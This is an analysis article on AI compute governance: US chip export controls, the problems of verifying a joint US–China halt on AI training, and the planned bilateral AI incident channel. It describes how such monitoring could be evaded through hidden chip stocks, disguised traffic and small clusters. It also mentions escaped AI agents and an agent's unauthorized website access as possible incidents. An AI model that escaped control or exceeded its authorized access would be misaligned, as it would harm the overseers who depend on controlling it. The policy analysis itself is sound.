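Chips are a more reliable chokepoint because a company cannot download them. On November 16, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centers in third countries. The new rule requires a license to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China itself can buy nothing more advanced than Nvidia's H200, and only with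 a license.

Such controls might delay the next Chinese model, but they don't affect weights already public. Their effect also depends on how soon China can make good chips of its own. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s while it tries to build its own supply, and that it is "probably many years behind." But he was defending his government's policy, and low orders could also mean that Chinese companies are finding substitutes.

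### What a joint halt would need

If the leading countries stopped together, none would lose ground to the others. But each would want proof that the others had stopped, and much of the equipment for providing it is unfinished.

Governments would first have to find the chips. It helps that a few factories make nearly all advanced chips and that relatively few large data centers hold most of the world's AI computing power. Smuggled chips are harder to trace because they lack sales records, and a country that expected a halt might stockpile chips beforehand. Barnett also expects governments to resist inspections of military data centers. He suggests that checking satellite images, electricity supplies and shipping records could partly replace these inspections.

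Inspectors would then have to monitor what the chips were doing. Ideally, a data center could keep serving customers while they confirmed that nobody was training a prohibited model. That would require monitoring tools that can withstand an attack by the government under inspection, and today's tools are mostly prototypes. In the meantime, a country could switch off or disconnect its chips and let its rivals' inspectors confirm this. Rivals could believe this crude method, but it would deprive hospitals, banks and everyone else of models that were causing no harm.

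A halt longer than a few months would probably need limits on research too, because better methods would reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model. Barnett suggests regular interviews with leading researchers, who he thinks are few enough that a secret government project would have trouble recruiting them unnoticed. The interviews would intrude on scientists who had done nothing wrong and would miss research done by AI systems.

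Barnett and colleagues also describe a simpler agreement between countries to stop making new AI chips. Rivals could verify this from satellite images and electricity use, because chip factories are large and hard to hide. But existing chips would keep working, so the agreement would do little in an emergency. It would have more effect the earlier it began. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years.

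The plan for a "last-minute wake-up" is the closest to an emergency measure. Governments would act only after AI had caused substantial harm. They would deal with the immediate crisis first, then build a worldwide system to monitor computing. Its weakness is that officials would need monitoring tools and chip records when they had the least time to create them.

Enforcement is another difficulty. Barnett says that in extreme cases, countries might have to use military force to disrupt a violator's AI development. A mistaken inspection could then start a war, so the standard of proof would have to be very high. As a much milder first step, he recommends that governments tell each other where their major AI data centers are.

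### Why training is easier to check than use

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so even a small hidden stock can matter. Suppose a country has a million AI chips and hides 1,000 of them, or 0.1 percent. If training a model normally takes 10,000 chips, training it on the hidden ones would take at least ten times as long. But if each copy of the finished model runs on eight chips, the hidden ones could run 125 copies at once. Inspections good enough to prevent secret training could therefore still miss enough chips to run many copies of a model in secret.

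AI use is also harder to classify. A government that allowed ordinary use would have to distinguish a dangerous request from millions of harmless ones running on similar chips, or prove that each machine ran only approved models. Because nobody can verify that every copy of a model is gone, the checks would have to continue indefinitely.

Training may become harder to check. Even at the slowest rate of improvement that Barnett cites, within two years the 1,000 hidden chips in the example would be nearly enough for the same training run. Developers are also learning to spread training across small clusters. Internet providers might notice the data moving between clusters, but a skilled government could try to disguise that traffic.

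A joint halt is therefore much more practical before anyone has trained the dangerous model. Afterward, inspectors would have to search for clusters small enough to fit in an ordinary office.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China do not have an agreement of this kind. They agreed in 2023 to open talks about AI emergencies, but when officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, says in the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that China naturally sees any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap." The two countries did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

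Anthropic's Mythos renewed interest in an emergency channel in the spring of 2026. On September 25, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for incidents. China confirmed both the next day. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the United States promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China promised it "in November 2026."

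The announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify a warning or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom.

Experts disagree about how serious an incident should be for the US and China to use their planned channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent's unauthorized access to a website in either country could be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an intrusion like the July breach crossed from one country into the other, it would meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's.

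A low threshold would produce earlier warnings, but it could embarrass companies and reveal weaknesses to a rival. Triolo adds that both governments would first need technical staff to handle the warnings and rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal rule, so if a developer reported an escaped agent only to California, federal officials would probably be unable to warn Beijing.

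In a speech about a week before Trump and Xi met again, Bessent said the dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He said the two countries were still establishing the incident channel.

At the November 19 meeting in Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said the two presidents also agreed that people must be involved in any major military decision that uses AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*,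 and neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

No public statement appears to confirm that the incident channel is operating or that the formal exchange planned for November took place. Even a working channel would only carry warnings. These could keep one country from mistaking the other's escaped agent for a deliberate attack, but they could not prove that either country had stopped training a model.

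The American effort to stay ahead may also make a stronger agreement harder to reach. The United States announced its new chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Such controls protect the lead that would let the United States pause briefly without falling behind, but they also reinforce the Chinese suspicion that American talk of AI safety is meant to hold China back. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
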